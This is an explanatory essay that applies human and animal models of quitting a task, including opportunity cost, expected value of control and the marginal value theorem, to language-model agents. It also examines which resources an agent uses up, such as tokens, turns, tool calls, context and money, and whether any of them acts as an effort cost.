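# What Counts as Effort Cost and Opportunity Cost for a Language-Model Agent

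## How human models explain quitting a task

Quitting a task means stopping before it is finished, when it is still possible to continue. Psychologists, economists and biologists have built formal models of when people and animals quit. In most of these models, quitting depends on how the likely benefit of further work compares with its cost and with the available alternatives. Language-model agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by taking actions and reading the results, also have to stop at some point, and the human models are an obvious place to look for an explanation of when and why.

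Suppose a person has spent forty minutes on a logic puzzle. Half the grid is full, but she has placed nothing for the last fifteen minutes. She could keep going, start an easier puzzle, read a book or go to bed. Now suppose a user has asked an agent to repair a program so that a certain test passes. The agent has edited the code, run the test and read the error message a dozen times, and the test still fails. It could try another edit or tell the user that the repair has not worked. The person might stop because she is tired or bored, because it is late, or because she suspects she has misread a clue. We would need an argument before applying any of these reasons to the agent.

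A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and the computing it uses is usually measured in tokens too. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, the harness, runs the tools it requests (a test, a web search, a change to a file) and returns the results as text. One cycle of action and result is a turn. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so on a long task the harness may have to drop or condense earlier turns. The model's tendencies come from training. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text. They then have it make complete attempts at tasks (rollouts), score each attempt with a number, the reward, and adjust the model so that the kinds of output that received a high reward become more likely. An attempt ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool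 request, or when the harness enforces a limit. The agent quits only in the first case, and its "decision" means which output it produces and what would change that output.

### The general quitting rule

A quitting rule states the conditions under which a person or agent stops working on a task. The human models differ in their details, but most of them fit one form:

continue while G > E + O

Here G is the expected gain from the next stretch of work. E is the effort cost, or how much working on the task reduces its value to whoever decides whether to continue. O is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up by continuing for that stretch. If the task yields a reward only on completion, G is p × V, where p is the chance that the next stretch completes the task and V is the value of completing it.

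Here is an example of the rule with invented numbers. Suppose the solver values finishing the puzzle at 50 points and thinks she has a 20% chance of finishing in the next ten minutes. The effort cost of concentrating for those ten minutes is 4 points, and the opportunity cost of not reading her book is 5. The expected gain is 10 and the total cost is 9, so she continues. After ten minutes without success, she lowers her estimate for the next ten to 15%. The expected gain falls to 7.5 while the costs stay the same, so she stops.

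The effort that the alternative would take has to be subtracted from its value, or else effort counts only against continuing. The comparison also has to cover the best plan available from here, which may take much longer than the next few minutes. Suppose the solver needs three stretches of work to test a promising idea, at a total effort cost of 15, and the idea has a 60% chance of finishing a puzzle worth 50. The expected reward is 30, so the plan is clearly a good one. But the first stretch finishes nothing, so she would quit at once if she considered only that stretch.

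Researchers agree less about what belongs under E, or whether it should be a separate term. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* sorts existing proposals by what limits performance: the energy a task consumes, the pull of less demanding and more pleasant tasks, and the structure of the information-processing system, which has bottlenecks and a limited number of units to devote to control. Theories of depletion and fatigue build on the energy limit, while the most influential theory that doesn't assume a store of energy builds on the pull of other tasks.

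### Felt effort as a signal of opportunity cost

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013), Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues asked why certain mental tasks feel unpleasant to keep up, and why people get worse at them over time. Their argument starts from executive function, the mental processes that hold a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. These processes can serve only a limited number of tasks at once, so using them on one task means withholding them from another. The opportunity cost of the chosen task is the value of the next-best use of those processes.

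On this account, the brain compares the costs and benefits of the current task with those of other uses of the same mental processes, and the person experiences the result as effort. This feeling motivates the person to stop using those processes on the current task. Performance then falls because the person puts less into the task, which can happen without any mental resource running out.

The account helps explain why the same puzzle is harder to stick with when a phone full of unread messages lies next to it. It could also explain why seeing feels effortless even though it takes a great deal of processing in the brain, if people can't put the visual system to any other use.

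Of the thirty commentaries the journal printed with the article, *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013) raises the objection that matters most for a quitting rule. It supports the general move away from resources and towards motivation and value, but finds the specific proposal about opportunity costs problematic. It prefers the simpler view that exerting cognitive control (steering one's thought and action towards a goal, against habit or distraction) carries an intrinsic subjective cost. On this view, concentrating is unpleasant in itself, whatever else the person could be doing.

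Kurzban and colleagues replied to the commentaries by defending a cost-benefit account of effort. This account is broader than the position the commentaries criticized, because it can include an intrinsic cost of effort among other costs. The original article had already left some room for this, since it held that opportunity costs and other calculations of cost and benefit together determine how much effort a person expends. The disagreement is therefore limited to what the feeling of effort mainly tracks, and whether any cost would remain if the alternatives were worth nothing.

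The time at which someone quits a puzzle is not enough to distinguish the opportunity-cost view from the intrinsic view. Both predict that a solver will quit sooner with a phone next to the puzzle. On the opportunity-cost view, this is because the phone makes the puzzle feel more effortful. On the intrinsic view, the puzzle feels just as effortful as before, but the solver has a better alternative. In the general rule, the phone raises the sum E + O on either view.

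The opportunity-cost and intrinsic-cost explanations make different predictions when the alternative is worthless. If effort has only an opportunity cost, a person with nothing better to do should continue as long as there is any chance of success. If effort also has an intrinsic cost, she should stop once the probability of success times its value (p × V) falls below that cost. A defender of the opportunity-cost view can answer that people always have a worthwhile alternative, since daydreaming and planning tomorrow use the same mental resources. This is a fair answer, but it makes the view hard to test on people, because a researcher can rarely reduce the value of the alternative to zero.

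A more recent dispute concerns the feeling of effort. *When do we experience effort?* groups the model of Kurzban and colleagues with other cost-based accounts, some of which concern direct costs such as metabolic resources or damage to the body, and claims that there are decisive objections to the whole group. If that is right, the experience of effort is not a signal of cost. The quitting rule would still hold, because it requires a cost to affect choice but doesn't require anyone to feel that cost. This is useful for studying agents, because researchers can observe their choices but not their feelings, if they have any.

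Effort cost can be measured through choice alone. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) adapted a method economists use to measure how much less people value money when they have to wait for it, replacing the wait with a harder task. If someone were indifferent between 5 dollars for a hard task and 4 dollars for an easy one, for example, the extra effort would cost her 1 dollar. The measured cost varied with the task's load, the size of the reward, and the person's age and general inclination to engage in thinking. The method doesn't require deciding where the cost comes from, so the result may include some opportunity cost if the harder task also prevents more daydreaming.

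### The expected value of control

The rule so far has only two options, continuing and stopping. People also work harder or less hard, and a theory from neuroscience covers this. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed it to explain the activity of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that researchers had linked to a long list of functions, from reward processing to the selection of actions. Their suggestion was that the region has one underlying function, the allocation of control according to its expected value. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* puts it, the theory aims to explain whether, where and how much control a person allocates to an activity, with habitual processes as the default. The formula is:

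EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The state is the situation the person is in. The signal is a setting of control, with an identity (what the person directs control at) and an intensity (how much control she applies). For each possible outcome, the formula multiplies its value by its probability given the signal and the state. It adds up these products and subtracts the cost of the signal, which rises with intensity. The person adopts the signal with the highest total.

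The value of an outcome is the immediate reward plus the highest EVC available from the new state, discounted because it lies in the future. The second term gives value to the first stretch of the three-stretch plan, which brings no immediate reward but leads to a state close to success.

Suppose our solver can work lightly, with a 20% chance of success at an effort cost of 2, or intensely, with a 50% chance at an effort cost of 10. Stopping is worth 0. If the solution is worth 30, light work comes to 6 − 2 = 4 and intense work to 15 − 10 = 5, so she works intensely. If it is worth 20, light work comes to 2 and intense work to 0, so she works lightly. If it is worth 8, both totals are negative and she stops. So if the solution's value falls gradually, she works lightly for a while before quitting, which the two-option rule could not describe.

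The probabilities matter as much as the value. If a solution is still worth 30 but intense work raises the chance of success only from 20% to 30%, intense work comes to 9 − 10 = −1, and light work is the better choice. Psychologists use the term efficacy for how much the outcome depends on a person's performance rather than on things beyond their control. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested reward and efficacy separately. Participants invested more control when it was more rewarding and when it was more efficacious, and the two factors had separate effects on electrical activity recorded from the scalp. This is good evidence for both factors on the benefit side of the formula. It concerns how hard people work at a task, so applying it to when they quit is an inference, though a natural one.

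Shenhav and colleagues take the cost of control as given, so their theory is compatible with the intrinsic view and would also work if the cost turned out to reflect forgone opportunities. Their formula has no separate term for the alternative task. Alternatives enter through the comparison between control signals, since a signal can direct control at a different task. The formula also doesn't depend on anatomy, so it could describe the choices of a system without a cingulate cortex, provided that someone can specify the signals and their costs.

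### The marginal value theorem

Neither of these models includes a way to value the alternative when it consists of many possible tasks, most of which the person has not yet seen. Biologists solved a version of this problem for animals looking for food. The longer an animal feeds in one patch of berries, the more slowly it finds the next berry, but it eats nothing while traveling to another patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, according to which the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average reward rate, which is the reward it earns per unit of time over the whole environment, including travel time.

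The derivation is short, and the version here follows Santini (2019), in *A Random Walk on Area Restricted Search*, with slightly different symbols. Let g(t) be the total gain from a patch after a stay of length t, and let T be the average travel time between patches. Each cycle of travelling and feeding takes T + t and brings g(t). Over many cycles the average reward rate is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

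Ecologists know this expression as Holling's disk equation, after an experiment in which a blindfolded research assistant picked up scattered disks of sandpaper. The animal does best with the stay that makes R(t) as large as possible. Differentiating gives

R′(t) = [g′(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)²

and this is zero when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t) = R(t)

The left-hand side is the current rate of gain in the patch, and the right-hand side is the average reward rate. The solution is a maximum as long as the patch has diminishing returns, meaning that g′(t) falls as t grows. Staying longer then raises the average while the current rate is above it, and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it.

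For a worked example, let g(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)). The patch holds 100 units in all, and the animal gathers them at a rate of g′(t) = 10e^(−t/10), which starts at 10 per minute and declines. Putting both expressions into the theorem and rearranging gives

e^(t/10) = 1 + (T + t)/10

This has no neat solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Travel time | Best stay | Gain per patch | Average reward rate |
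|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 57.6 | 4.24 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 77.8 | 2.22 |

The patches are the same in both rows. The animal should leave with 42% of the food uneaten when journeys are short, and stay until only 22% is left when they are long. An observer who knew nothing about the patch's surroundings might mistake leaving early for impatience and staying longer for stubbornness.

The richness of a patch matters only in comparison with the rest. If every patch held 200 units instead of 100, the best length of stay would not change, because the current rate and the average rate would both double. But if one patch held 200 units while the others held 100 and lay 5 minutes apart, the animal should stay there for about 15.5 minutes, until the rate in that patch had fallen to the usual 4.24 units per minute.

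The theorem is a special case of the general quitting rule. Over a very short stretch, the gain is the current rate times the length of the stretch, the opportunity cost is R times the same length, and E is zero. An effort cost changes the moment of leaving only if it falls unequally on staying and on the alternative. The animal should leave earlier if staying costs more, and later if the alternative does. For example, with journeys of 5 minutes and no effort cost, the best stay is 8.6 minutes. If feeding costs 1 unit per minute and travelling costs nothing, the best stay falls to about 7.7 minutes. If only travelling costs 1 unit per minute, it rises to about 9.5. If both cost 1 unit per minute, it remains 8.6, because the average rate falls by exactly 1 however long the animal stays.

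The same mathematics applies to searches for things other than food. Santini gives the example of a traveller who wants a cheap hotel in Paris and has several booking sites to try. Each further price on the same site is less likely to beat the lowest one so far, and logging in to the next site corresponds to the journey to the next berry patch.

A stuck solver, by contrast, gains nothing until she solves the puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is worth 100 and each minute of work has about a 10% chance of producing the solution. The chance of having solved it by minute t is then 1 − e^(−t/10), and the expected gain, seen from the start, follows the same curve as in the worked example. But the 8.6-minute leaving time does not apply to her. If she gets that far without success, the next minute still has the same 10% chance as the first, so if it was right to start, it is right to go on. As her attempts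 fail, however, she normally becomes less confident that the puzzle is one she can solve.

Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, work out this side of the problem. They point out that the marginal value theorem assumes an animal that already knows the average reward rate of its environment, and that it gives no account of how the animal would learn this from experience. In their theory, leaving is a matter of statistical inference. The simplest case has two kinds of patch that do not run out, a rich kind where finds come at the rate λ_H and a poor kind where they come at the lower rate λ_L. After K finds in time t, the logarithm of the odds that the patch is rich is

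K × ln(λ_H/λ_L) − (λ_H − λ_L) × t + ln(p_H/p_L)

where p_H and p_L are the shares of the two kinds in the environment. Each find moves the odds up by a fixed step, and every minute without one moves them steadily down. The forager leaves when the odds fall below a threshold.

In the puzzle example, each number placed in the grid counts as a find. Suppose a puzzle within the solver's reach yields a find every five minutes on average, a puzzle beyond her yields one every twenty, and she meets both kinds equally often. Fifteen minutes without a find lower the log-odds that the puzzle is within her reach by 0.15 × 15 = 2.25, which reduces the probability from 50% to about 10%. A single find would raise the log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39, which offsets about nine minutes without one.

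For patches that do run out, Kilpatrick and colleagues find that leaving when the current rate matches the environmental rate is a good rule under a wide range of conditions. It breaks down when the forager is very uncertain about how much food the patch holds. Then even an ideal forager tends to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. Staying too long therefore doesn't prove that a quitting rule is bad, since the forager may have had no way of knowing how much food the patch held.

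### Why past spending drops out

A sunk cost is what has been spent and cannot be recovered, whatever is done next. The solver's forty minutes are a sunk cost. None of the rules above contains a term for it, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let S be the sunk cost, and measure the total result of each option from the beginning. Continuing comes to G − E − S. Stopping and turning to the alternative comes to O − S. Continuing is better when

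G − E − S > O − S

and S cancels. It would cancel just the same if she had spent four minutes or four hundred. A forward-looking rule compares only those things that still depend on the choice, and no choice will bring the forty minutes back. (People do not reliably follow such a rule, as the experiments on sunk cost show.)

In the marginal value theorem, too, the journey an animal has already made doesn't affect how long it should stay in a patch. The best stay depends on T, the average length of the journeys, because the animal must make another one after leaving. If journeys usually take 5 minutes but the animal took 20 to reach this patch, it should still leave after 8.6 minutes, because the long trip is sunk and only the next one can still be avoided.

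The past can legitimately affect the decision in other ways. Earlier work may have left a half-full grid, which raises the chance of finishing soon. Earlier failures are evidence about the puzzle, as in the calculation above. And if the solver has only an hour in total, forty minutes of work leave her twenty. In each case the past matters because it changes the solver's prospects, so two solvers with the same prospects should make the same choice even if one has worked ten times as long. This makes the sunk-cost error hard to detect from outside, since someone who continues after a long effort may be doing so because of the work already done or because she is closer to finishing.

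### The variables to fill in

To apply any of these models, one has to find a value, or at least a direction of change, for five variables.

| Variable | Place in the models | The person at the puzzle | The agent at the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | p in the general rule; the outcome probabilities in EVC | Her odds of finishing in the time she would give it | The odds that further edits make the test pass |
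| Value of success | V; the values of outcomes in EVC | What a finished grid is worth to her | What a passing test counts for in the agent's choices |
| Effort cost | E; Cost(signal) | What she would pay to avoid the concentration | What further turns take away from the task's value in those choices, if anything |
| Alternative | O; the average reward rate R | The book, an easier puzzle, sleep | Reporting failure, or another task if there is one |
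| Past spending | No term of its own; acts through progress, evidence and what remains of a limit | Forty minutes | A dozen failed edits |

A single observed stop is not enough to infer these values. If the solver puts the puzzle down after an hour, she may have lost confidence that she can solve it, stopped caring about the result, or remembered the book, and the same rule fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one variable and hold the others constant, as Frömer and colleagues did with reward and efficacy, or measure one independently, as Westbrook and colleagues did with effort cost.

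## Listing what an agent spends and deciding which spending is a cost to it

Effort cost is the hardest of the five variables to fill in for an agent. The puzzle solver can report that concentrating is unpleasant, and she may give up money to avoid more of it. The dozen edits made by the agent at the failing test took computing, time and somebody's money, but using these may not have made a thirteenth edit less likely. The practical way to begin is to list what a run uses, and then ask which items affect the agent's choice to continue.

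### What a run uses up

An agent's run uses output tokens, turns, tool calls, space in the context window, clock time and money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides budgets into internal ones, for the agent's own computation, and external ones, for its actions. To decide which spending is a cost to the agent, it is more useful to ask who bears the cost of each item and whether it can run out.

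Output tokens are everything the model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. The model's provider bills them to the operator, the person or organisation running the agent. Under a subscription, tokens count against a usage limit instead of being billed individually. On claude.ai, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measures each user's limit in tokens, and everything the model reads or writes counts towards it. The model itself has no stock of tokens that runs down. Providers cap the output of a single request, but the next request comes with a new allowance.

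Later turns usually cost the operator more than earlier ones, because the harness normally sends the whole history back to the model each turn. If an agent takes 12 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 24,000 tokens long, but over the run the model processes 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) = 132,000 tokens of earlier history. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the increase but doesn't eliminate it.

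Tool calls may or may not cost money. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested models with a paid web search and with a calculator that ran locally for free. To put everything in one unit, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, define the cost of answering a question as

cost = token cost + Σᵢ (calls to tool i × price per call of tool i)

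With a limit of 100 calls per tool, a basic search agent made about 14 searches per question, at a total cost of 9.9 cents.

Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a context window of 1 million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, tool descriptions, messages, tool results and the model's own output take up space in the window. Compaction, which condenses earlier turns into a summary, frees space but may lose details. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. That effect belongs under the chance of success in the quitting rule, so treating it as an effort cost too would count it twice.

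A run's clock time is a loss to the person waiting for the result. A harness can also impose a time limit. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ended every run after 40 minutes. The model has no clock of its own, so if a test took an hour instead of a second but returned the same text, the model would receive the same input.

| Resource | Who pays | When it runs out | What renews it | What the agent can see |
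|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | The operator, or a subscriber's usage limit | At a cap on the request or the run | A new request or a higher cap | Its own text, but no running count unless someone supplies one |
| Turns | The operator, through tokens and time | Only at a cap set in the harness | A new run or a higher cap | Past turns, as long as they remain in the history |
| Tool calls | The operator, if the tool charges a fee | Only at a quota | A new run or a higher quota | Past calls; the price and quota only if told |
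| Context window | The operator, for the text in it | At the model's fixed maximum | Compaction or a fresh start | The text itself; the remaining space only if told |
| Clock time | Whoever is waiting | At a deadline or time limit | Nothing, though a deadline can move | Only what timestamps or tools report |
| Money | The operator | At a spending cap | More funds or a higher cap | Only what someone reports to it |

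### Bills, limits and decision costs

People often use the word "cost" for three things. A bill is what the operator owes for the run. A limit ends the run when usage reaches a set amount. A decision cost changes what the agent chooses by making it less inclined to continue.

For the puzzle solver, these usually go together. She uses her own evening, the evening ends, and she considers both facts when deciding whether to go on. An agent can have any one of them without the others. If an operator runs it overnight with no cap, it may produce a large bill without reaching a limit. If a researcher runs it on her own computer and stops it after 50 turns, it has a limit but produces hardly any bill. An agent whose training favoured short runs may give up early even on free hardware with no cap, so turns have a decision cost for it although no resource is scarce.

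The effort cost depends on who decides whether to continue. When the agent decides, only the decision cost belongs under E. Sometimes the operator instead watches the run and stops it when it gets too expensive. The bill is then an effort cost in the operator's quitting rule, because the operator both pays it and decides when to stop.

### Shadow price

When a resource is limited, an extra unit is valuable only if relaxing the limit would improve the result. Economists measure this value with the shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were relaxed. Its example is to make x² as small as possible when x must be at least 1. The best choice is x = 1, which gives a result of 1. Relaxing the limit to 0.99 lowers the result to 0.9801, an improvement of about 0.02 for a relaxation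 of 0.01, so the shadow price is 2. If the limit had been −1, the best choice would have been x = 0, and relaxing the limit would have changed nothing, so the shadow price would have been zero.

If an agent has a cap of 100,000 tokens and its task needs only 20,000, raising the cap does not help, so the shadow price of a token is zero. The operator still pays for the 20,000 tokens, so a resource can have a market price even when its shadow price is zero.

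The shadow price is positive only when the cap binds, meaning the agent could do better with a higher cap. Suppose a task is worth 100 points and is equally likely to need any number of tokens between 10,000 and 30,000. Under a cap of 20,000, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing. Another 1,000 tokens would raise this to 55%, which is worth 5 points, so the shadow price is 0.005 points per token. Under a cap of 100,000, it is zero again.

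Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, apply the idea to many questions that share one token budget. In their model a question gains nothing from the first τ tokens. Its value then rises quickly, reaches a peak and declines:

φ(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) for t ≥ τ

Here α is how steeply the value rises at first, and β is how quickly the returns diminish. Each question should receive tokens until the slope of its value curve equals the shared shadow price λ. If the value at that point, after t tokens, is no more than λt, the question should receive none.

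Suppose a question has a threshold of 2,000 tokens and a peak value of 100 points at 3,000 tokens. When tokens are abundant and their price is zero, the question should get all 3,000. At a price of 20 points per thousand tokens, it should get about 2,830, which bring 98 points and are worth 57. At a price of 40, the best positive allocation is about 2,700 tokens, but these bring only 95 points and are worth 108, so the question should get nothing. As the price rises, the allocation shrinks only slightly before it drops to zero.

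Wan and colleagues report that their system achieves up to three times the accuracy of an equal split when tokens are scarce. But software outside the model calculates the price and sets each question's limit, so the allocator, not the model, uses the price to decide when to abandon a question. Allocation also doesn't help when there is enough for everything. *ERRAND* (2026), which studies how to maintain an agent's memory under a budget, proves that the order in which jobs draw on the budget has no benefit if the cap doesn't bind. In its experiments, the measured benefit in such cases was indistinguishable from zero.

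A positive shadow price gives an agent a reason to use its tokens carefully, but the agent may ignore that reason or not know about it. If the agent could use the tokens for another task instead, their shadow price already reflects the value of that task, so the price belongs under opportunity cost and should not be counted again elsewhere.

### How limits and prices reach the model

An agent can respond to a resource during a run only if the model's input includes some information about it. Anthropic's current documentation describes several arrangements that differ a good deal in how much of this information the model receives.

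The most direct case is a visible budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a token budget for everything it does in response to one user message, and a countdown of what remains. Thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text all count toward it. In Anthropic's example, the agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and checks a program for security problems over three requests. It generates 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results, so the countdown ends at about 81,000. The client program sends about 20,800 tokens of input over those requests, because it resends the history each time. The bill covers that input as well as the 15,000 tokens of output, so the countdown doesn't measure the bill.

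Anthropic also describes the task budget as advisory, and the model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A separate setting caps the output of each request. The countdown is meant to let the model pace itself and end in an orderly way, for example by summarising what it has found. If the budget runs out, a new user message such as "Continue" starts a fresh one. The feature is still in beta, and Anthropic does not offer it in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

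Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive notices about the space in their context window. The system states the size of the window at the start and, after each tool call, reports how much is left. When Anthropic introduced these notices, it said in *Understanding the context window* that it had trained the models to use them to "persist in the task until the very end", so the intended response to a falling count was to keep working rather than stop early to save space. Experiments are needed to show how models actually respond to an apparent shortage of context. No other Claude model receives the notices, so most current models have no running report of the space that remains.

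Despite its name, the effort setting is more like a person's general inclination to think than the effort she has put in this evening, because work doesn't use it up. It stays the same over fifty turns unless the operator changes it. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the operator can choose among levels from low to max, and the level affects all the tokens in a response, including tool calls. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts. Levels also aren't comparable between companies. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used light reasoning settings from five providers and found averages ranging from 33 to 2,639 reasoning tokens per call.

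A harness can enforce a cap without telling the model about it. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets an operator cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. In one example, an agent runs the tests in its first turn, reads two files in its second, edits the program and reruns the tests in its third, and reports success in its fourth. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before the edit, and a cap of three would have stopped it after the fix but before the report. An observer who saw only that the run had ended might wrongly conclude that the agent had given up.

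The spending cap is less exact. The harness can record a response's cost only after the response arrives, so total spending can exceed the cap by that cost, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

### What an unseen cap can change

Suppose two copies of the agent work on the same failing test, one with a hidden cap of 50 turns and the other with a hidden cap of 500. Up to turn 50 they receive the same kinds of input, and nothing in that input depends on the cap. If h is the text the model has received so far, a is its next output and B is the hidden cap, then as long as the run continues,

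Pr(a | h, B) = Pr(a | h)

The two copies are equally likely to give up at any point before turn 50. The smaller cap will end more runs, but it cannot make the agent more careful on turn 49. This holds only if the cap doesn't change the text the model reads. For example, if the harness shortens tool results as the limit approaches, the model can respond to the shorter results.

The search agents of Liu and colleagues fit this argument. An agent that wasn't shown its budget averaged 13.8 searches under a cap of 30 and 14.2 under a cap of 100. Most runs ended for reasons other than reaching the cap, so the extra allowance was worth little to it.

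A cap on turns can have a large effect in training even if the agent never sees it. Suppose developers stop every rollout at 50 turns and give unfinished ones a reward of zero. A thorough method would succeed 90% of the time but needs 60 turns, while a quick method succeeds 60% of the time and needs 20. Under the cap, the thorough method always gets a reward of zero and the quick one averages 0.6, so training makes the quick method more likely. If the developers later raise the cap to 500 turns, the agent will probably keep using the quick method, because raising the cap doesn't undo the earlier training. Its behaviour would then look like a response to scarce turns even though turns are plentiful.

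Developers can also build penalties for resource use into training. *CLAUSE* (2025) subtracts penalties for tokens, delay and other resources from the reward, and adjusts them to keep average use within set limits. After such training, an agent may use fewer tokens even if it was never shown the penalties.

### Three tests for an effort cost

We propose to call something an effort cost for an agent only if it passes three tests:

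1. Work uses it up.
2. The agent's policy can respond to it. (A policy is the rule that links the text a model has received to the probabilities of what it does next.)
3. Raising it, with the reward held fixed, makes the agent less willing to continue.

Spending a resource is a cost to the agent only if work uses the resource up and the policy can respond to its use. The effort setting doesn't qualify, because work doesn't use it up. Neither does a bill that nobody mentions to the agent and that played no part in training, because the policy can't respond to it. The agent doesn't need a counter showing what it has used, since it can learn to respond to the length of its own history.

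Raising the cost is the hardest to do properly, because the chance of success has to stay the same. If an experimenter cuts the budget for a 20,000-token task from 100,000 tokens to 15,000, the agent may stop because it can no longer finish, so the cut changes p rather than E. A better experiment would keep the budget at 100,000 and make the countdown fall twice as fast. The task would appear to use 40,000 tokens and would still fit easily. The shadow price would be zero in both conditions, so an agent that understood its position would have no reason to stop sooner. If it did stop sooner, token use would be affecting it much as the intrinsic cost of control is supposed to affect a person, unless it had misread the countdown.

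The experiment also needs a control for the extra words in the prompt. Nabi and colleagues included one in a study of 136 small program-repair tasks, each run four times per condition. When a cap was enforced but not announced, adding a neutral sentence about the batch of evaluations raised the success rate from 53.5% to 60.7%. Announcing the cap instead raised it to 57.9%. Without this control, the announcement would have looked helpful, but it did no better than the neutral sentence.

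In another condition, Nabi and colleagues stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but didn't enforce it. The model used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, compared with 10,088 when no budget was mentioned. Of 544 runs, 121 continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 without a stated budget. The stated budget was at most a weak deterrent. But the model was a fairly small open one, and it had no easy way to give up because the harness kept prompting it for another repair unless three replies contained no code. We can therefore infer little from this result about larger agents that can end a run with a report.

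The evidence on tool calls is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that models responded unevenly to information about cost, sometimes in counterproductive ways, and often exceeded explicit budgets. Liu and colleagues limited an agent to 10 calls per tool and found that it made 7.9 searches on average when it couldn't see the limit and 8.5 when a tracker displayed it, while accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. The tracker seems to have encouraged the agent to use the calls available, whereas a cost would discourage their use. But the tracker also came with advice on how to use the budget, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the displayed numbers.

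| Resource | Does work use it up? | Can the policy respond? | Does raising it deter the agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Yes | Yes, with a countdown or after suitable training | Weakly at most in Nabi and colleagues | Possible cost, unproven |
| Turns | Yes | Yes, since the history shows them | Not tested in these studies | Possible cost, depending on training |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes, since the history shows them | Unevenly in Wu and colleagues | Possible cost, unreliable |
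| Context window | Yes, until compaction | Partly; precisely only with notices | Unproven; Anthropic trained two models to persist | Not shown to be a cost |
| Clock time | Yes | Only if something reports it or training priced it | Not tested in these studies | Usually no cost to the agent |
| Money | Yes | Only if someone reports it or training priced it | Unevenly, when models learn the price of a tool | Usually a bill only |

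These results apply to one model in one harness. The same model may treat tokens as a cost only when it sees a countdown of those remaining, and two models with the same countdown may differ because of their training. Turns are a promising candidate for a cost to the agent because it can count them without help from the harness, at least until compaction removes the early ones. Money is the least promising candidate, even though it is usually what the operator cares about most.

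## Whether token counts measure effort

Output tokens are a possible cost to an agent, but no experiment described so far shows that using them makes an agent much less willing to continue. Researchers often skip this question and treat the number of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before answering, as the model's effort. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), for example, calls reasoning tokens "an approximation of model effort". In its experiments, models allocated work in cases where the worker's enjoyment could conflict with accuracy. Nine of ten models used fewer tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low. If token counts measure effort, these models tried less hard when more depended on the answer. But high stakes may have made the decision easier, and we can't tell from the token count which explanation is right.

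### Reasoning tokens and response times

The usual evidence for counting tokens as effort comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). De Varda and colleagues gave the same problems to human volunteers and to large reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The seven types of problem included arithmetic, syllogisms and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda timed the volunteers to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

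Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study, reasoned at greater length on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so the token count is only a rough guide to how long people need for a particular problem. The correlation of 0.97 is between averages for only seven types.

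Critics responded in three letters to the journal, *PNAS*. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also noted that models write long reasoning even for trivial questions such as 2 + 2, and suggested that the length reflects habits learned in training rather than what the problem needs. Hu argued that reasoning text may help the model produce its next words without recording the underlying computation. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

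De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter. They defended the correlation as an empirical finding that needs an explanation, whether or not the mechanisms match. They also argued that the length of reasoning text can track difficulty even if the text isn't a faithful record of the computation. These are good answers to Hu and Dujmović. The objection from Vankov and colleagues matters more for quitting, because a habit of writing at length about certain problems would reveal little about how a model weighs whether to generate another thousand tokens.

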